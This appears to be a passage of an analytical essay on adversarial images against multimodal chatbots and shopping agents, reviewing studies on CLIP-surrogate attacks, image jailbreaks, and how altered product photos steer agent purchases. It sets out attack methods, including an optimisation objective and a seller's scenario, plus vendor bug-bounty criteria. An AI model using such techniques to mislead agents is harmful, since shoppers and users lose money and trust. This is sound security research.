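2. An image that exploits those weaknesses makes a chatbot misread what it sees.
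3. Misreading lets an attacker cause harm.
4. So the products are insecure.

A lot of evidence supports premises 1 and 2, but premise 3 is doubtful. The main test on Bard provides little evidence about it because nobody relied on the chatbots' answers.

### Do chatbots share the weaknesses, and do they misread?

One recent result seems to count against premise 1. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock webshop that shows five products at a time. In one test they altered a product's photograph to move its CLIP embedding closer to that of a text describing the attacker's goal. Four open models chose that product 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when its photograph was unaltered. They conclude that attacks on CLIP embeddings don't transfer to these models.

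The test can't show that, because it counts choices, not descriptions. A model could read the photograph just as the attacker intended and still prefer another product. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, found such a gap on GPT-4.1. Images computed on an ensemble of 19 CLIP models changed what it recognised more than half the time, for example from an apple to an orange. But in a separate test, altering a product's picture made GPT-4.1 choose that product only 7 percentage points more often. The webshop result therefore doesn't refute premise 1, and is a better objection to premise 3.

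Researchers have mostly tested premise 2 in conditions that suit the attacker, giving the chatbot a single picture and no text that reveals what it shows. On a web page, the picture is small and usually has a product name beside it. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They placed one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked a model to pick the first picture that fitted the attacker's description. The table shows how often it picked the altered one.

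| Picture size and page size, in pixels | No other text | Text about the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 and 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 and 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 and 512 | 55% | 38% |

Accurate text beside the picture and a larger page each lowered the success rate in every row. Premise 2 can still hold on a web page, but it does so less often than in a chat window. The attacker may also write the text.

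### A wrong description, a failed filter and a jailbreak

Reports on these attacks often run together three results that need different things from the image.

| Result | What the image has to do | Who is attacking | Tested on Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | Make the encoder misread the picture | Someone other than the user, if it is to do harm | Yes |
| Failed filter | Hide a face or violence from the filter but leave it clear enough to describe | Usually the user | Yes |
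| Jailbreak | Make the language model follow a request it would otherwise refuse | Usually the user | No |

Dong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks of closed models. Jailbreak images had already worked on open models, and the team's own images transferred to closed ones, so one might expect jailbreak images to transfer too.

An attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture won't necessarily work as a jailbreak. Almost any wrong embedding will produce a wrong description, whereas a jailbreak has to control what a particular language model writes. The Bard study gives some reason to doubt that these attacks can do that, since the attack that aimed at a chosen sentence did less than half as well as the attack on embeddings.

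Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks transferred little or not at all, even when computed on eight models at once, unless the models were nearly identical. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that this is because a picture reaches the language model as a change to its internal representations, which differ between models, while text is an input that all of them share.

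An attacker might settle for controlling the tone of an answer. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the open model MiniGPT-4 to compute images meant to make a chatbot describe the picture correctly but in a positive, negative or neutral tone. This could help someone spreading propaganda, or a company that wants chatbots to describe its share price positively. The table shows how often the answers had the intended tone.

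| Intended tone | LLaVA, original picture | LLaVA, altered picture | GPT-4o, original picture | GPT-4o, altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13% | 47% | 28% | 23% |
| Negative | 3% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Neutral | 84% | 59% | 67% | 83% |

On GPT-4o, the positive images made positive answers slightly rarer, and the negative ones had practically no effect. Only the neutral images seem to have worked, and two thirds of GPT-4o's answers were already neutral without them. The noise alone might explain the increase in neutral answers, because a chatbot may write more cautiously when a picture is harder to recognize. The comparison didn't include pictures with random noise, so it can't rule this out.

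The researchers gave the attack some help by making ten versions of each image and keeping the most successful one. But they used a single surrogate, which the Bard study suggests is a serious handicap, and an ensemble might do better on GPT-4o. So far, these figures offer little support for the claim that an attacker can covertly bias a closed model's answers.

### The same mistake in a chat and in a shop

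The same researchers object to premise 3. They argue that ordinary adversarial images are of little use against a chatbot's users, who would notice that the answers are wrong. This is often true, but it assumes that the user is looking at the picture.

A seller with a black phone could alter the product photograph so that models read the phone as white while people still see it as black.

Suppose a shopper saves the photograph, uploads it to a chatbot and asks what colour the phone is. The chatbot says it is white. The shopper can see that the phone is black, so they lose a few seconds and some trust in the chatbot, and the seller gains nothing.

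Now suppose the shopper uses an agent, a program in which a language model can click, type and place orders. The shopper tells it to buy the cheapest white phone on the site. The agent mistakes the black phone for a white one and orders it. Nobody looks at the photograph until the parcel arrives. The agent was trying to carry out the shopper's request, so a filter that watches for harmful instructions would not stop it. The seller has made a sale and can truthfully say that the photograph showed a black phone.

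The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the harm depends on whether the person relying on the answer can also see the picture. A blind person who asks a chatbot about the phone can't easily check the answer, and neither can a shopper whose agent buys without showing the photograph. If the agent shows the photograph and asks for approval before it pays, the shopper can check it, as a sighted chat user can.

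### What happened to web agents

Turning a black phone into a white one is among the changes that Wu and colleagues tried to make. Their study is the best early evidence for premise 3, because they measured what agents did and not only what they reported. They worked in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, and prepared 200 tasks in roughly this way:

1. They picked a task that the best available agent could complete without interference.
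2. They chose a picture that the agent came across on the way, and gave the attacker a goal that conflicted with the user's.
3. The attacker could alter only that picture, by at most 16 steps per pixel value. The picture took up less than 5% of the page.
4. The agent started on the page with the picture, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had come about.

For closed models the researchers adapted the method of the Bard study, using four versions of CLIP as surrogates. The program tries to

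maximise Σᵢ [cos(fᵢ(x), gᵢ(y)) − cos(fᵢ(x), gᵢ(y⁻))], subject to the limit on pixel changes

As before, fᵢ and gᵢ are the image and text encoders of CLIP model i. The text y describes what the attacker wants the model to see ("a white cellphone"), and y⁻ describes what the attacker wants to remove ("a black cellphone"). In a separate test on GPT-4V, 71% of the images produced the intended caption with the second term and 46% without it. With only one version of CLIP as the surrogate, the rate was between 9% and 31%.

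The main results are for agents built on GPT-4o. Some agents have a model caption each picture, then read the captions along with the page.

| Who writes the captions | What the attacker can see inside | Captions with the attacker's content | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | No captions | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 38% | 19% |
| An open captioning model | The captioning model | 92% | 31% |

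Images computed on CLIP changed 38% of the captions that GPT-4o wrote, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19% of the tasks. Roughly half of the misreadings did not achieve the attacker's goal. The agent also had the page's text and a screenshot, which may have corrected some of the errors.

Without captions, the rate fell to 10%. GPT-4o then saw the altered picture only as a small part of a screenshot, whereas writing a caption requires looking at the picture on its own, much as in a chat. Developers add captions to improve agents' performance, but in this test captions also nearly doubled the attack's success rate.

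Wu and colleagues give a higher figure, 67%, in their abstract, but in that test the attacker had full access to the open model that wrote captions for the GPT-4V agent. For images made without access to any part of the agent, the success rates were 10% and 19%, and even these rates assume that the agent reaches the page with the altered picture.

Still, 19% is a lot for a seller who can alter one photograph and leave it up for every agent that views it. The result is also a fairly pure case of harm through misreading. An attacker with full access to the captioning model could make it write out whole instructions, such as an order to upvote a post. The CLIP attack instead used short descriptions of what a picture shows, like the one of the white phone, so the agent was still pursuing the user's goal but had misread the picture.

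The researchers tried several defenses against the attack on the open captioning model. Telling GPT-4o to ignore suspicious instructions didn't help. Having it describe every picture separately, and trust its own description over the page's text, brought that attack's success rate close to zero. But GPT-4o then again views the altered picture on its own, which is when the CLIP attack works best. This defense also requires many more calls to the model, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

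### Agents that choose products

A seller can also mislead an agent by adding text to a listing instead of changing the picture. When Wu and colleagues tested this, the attacker succeeded about 40% of the time on GPT-4o, about twice the best result for CLIP images. If text works better, misread pictures may add little to the danger agents already face.

Jiang and colleagues give more evidence for this view. They showed agents pages with eight products or eight films and measured how often the agents picked the attacker's item. A random choice would pick it 12.5% of the time. One version of the attack rewrote only the item's description, and another changed both the description and the picture.

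| Model | Films, text only | Films, text and picture | Products, text only | Products, text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the advantage of combining the two, but it averages only 3.5 points. With 100 rounds per figure, no single difference means much. Still, the combined attack never did worse than text alone, so it probably helps a little.

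They also tested changing the picture alone, by adding noise to a product's picture that suggested something shoppers often search for, such as marble. GPT-4.1 chose the product 11.8% of the time before the change and 18.8% after it. The published percentages are consistent with 170 trials, in which case chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. On the open model Qwen-2.5-VL, the rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%, which is far too large an increase to attribute to chance.

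One reply, made by Wu and colleagues, is that altered pictures are harder to catch than altered text, and that a seller can more plausibly deny having tampered with a picture. The first claim holds for crude text but not for subtler text. When told that one of the eight items was manipulated, GPT-4.1 found items whose text called them the best 97% to 98% of the time. It found altered pictures only 20% of the time, and the subtler descriptions written by Jiang and colleagues 18.5% of the time. Hidden noise seems most useful to a seller who can't change the text, or who would get into trouble for writing something false.

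A test with prices produced much larger effects. In 200 scenarios, Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, showed models an expensive product and a cheap one and asked for the cheap one. They altered the expensive product's picture by at most 8/255, using two open chatbots as surrogates. GPT-4o then chose the expensive product 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%. With unaltered pictures, each model chose it 2% of the time. A visible "Best Deal" label worked less well, at 13% to 19%.

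The study also has the control that the Bard study lacked, which is random noise of the same strength. An agent built on an open model selected the expensive product in 7% of cases with random noise, compared with 4% with clean pictures and 82% with the computed noise.

However, the attacker in this test knew the page layout and where the product would appear, and the model only had to give the position of one click. A real seller uploads a photograph without knowing which products will surround it. Seip and Hein designed their own attack for this harder case, drawing the model's attention to one product wherever it appears among the five. On open models to which they had full access, the attack raised the product's share of choices from 20.7% to 83.7%. It worked almost as well on three of four models that other developers had derived from these.

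The attack failed on closed models. When shown an image computed on three open models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product at a rate within a few percentage points of the ordinary one. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes another attack on web agents, also calls transfer "inherently limited" when the change must be invisible and fit into a small part of the page.

This is the most serious evidence against premise 3 for the closed products of 2026, but it isn't decisive. Both target models are small, and the attack is aimed at the language model's internals, so it may transfer less well than an attack on the encoder. The newest encoder attacks mislead closed chatbots far more often than the 2024 CLIP attack did, and neither webshop study tried them. For now, premise 3 is well supported for agents built on open models. For agents built on closed models, it is supported by tests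 in which the attacker had some advantage, such as a page with few products or an agent that captions every picture.

### When a company would call it a vulnerability

A product that misreads pictures isn't necessarily insecure, even if misreading sometimes leads to harm. In 2023, two of the companies in the Bard study published rules for deciding this, and both based the decision on the consequences of the misreading.

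Google's (2023) criteria for which flaws in its AI products earn a reward are dated 26 October, twelve days after the second version of the Bard study appeared. Google accepts reports of adversarial inputs if an attacker can reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and exploit it. It excludes wrong outputs with no feasible path to harm. It also excludes jailbreaks in the attacker's own session, for which it has a separate reporting channel.

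In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* had announced a similar scheme. Microsoft rates an adversarial input as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately.

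By these rules, Bard's description of an ostrich as four people was not a security flaw. The pictures that got past its toxicity filter come closer to being one, because they defeated a safeguard Google had put in place. It is debatable whether a 36% success rate counts as reliable, though an attacker with several pictures to choose from wouldn't need a higher one. Dong and colleagues considered jailbreaks the graver danger, but Google would have paid nothing for one that the attacker produced in a private chat.

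The order for the black phone would probably count as a security failure under both sets of rules, because the seller causes an agent to spend someone else's money. Microsoft's rules might rate it critical if the agent pays without asking, but only important if the shopper has to approve the order.

Companies have an interest in defining security failures narrowly, because a broad definition would oblige them to pay for and fix many more flaws. Google's engineers later conceded that the scope of its AI rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. But the distinction between a misread picture and a security failure seems right. A chatbot that misreads pictures has a weakness in one component, and how much that matters depends on what the company connects to it.

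The researchers' best reply is that a company can use the same model in a chatbot one year and in an agent that can make purchases the next, and the encoder's errors will carry over unless somebody has fixed them. That is a good reason to report misreadings before anyone is harmed, but wrong descriptions alone don't show that the chatbots of 2023 were insecure.
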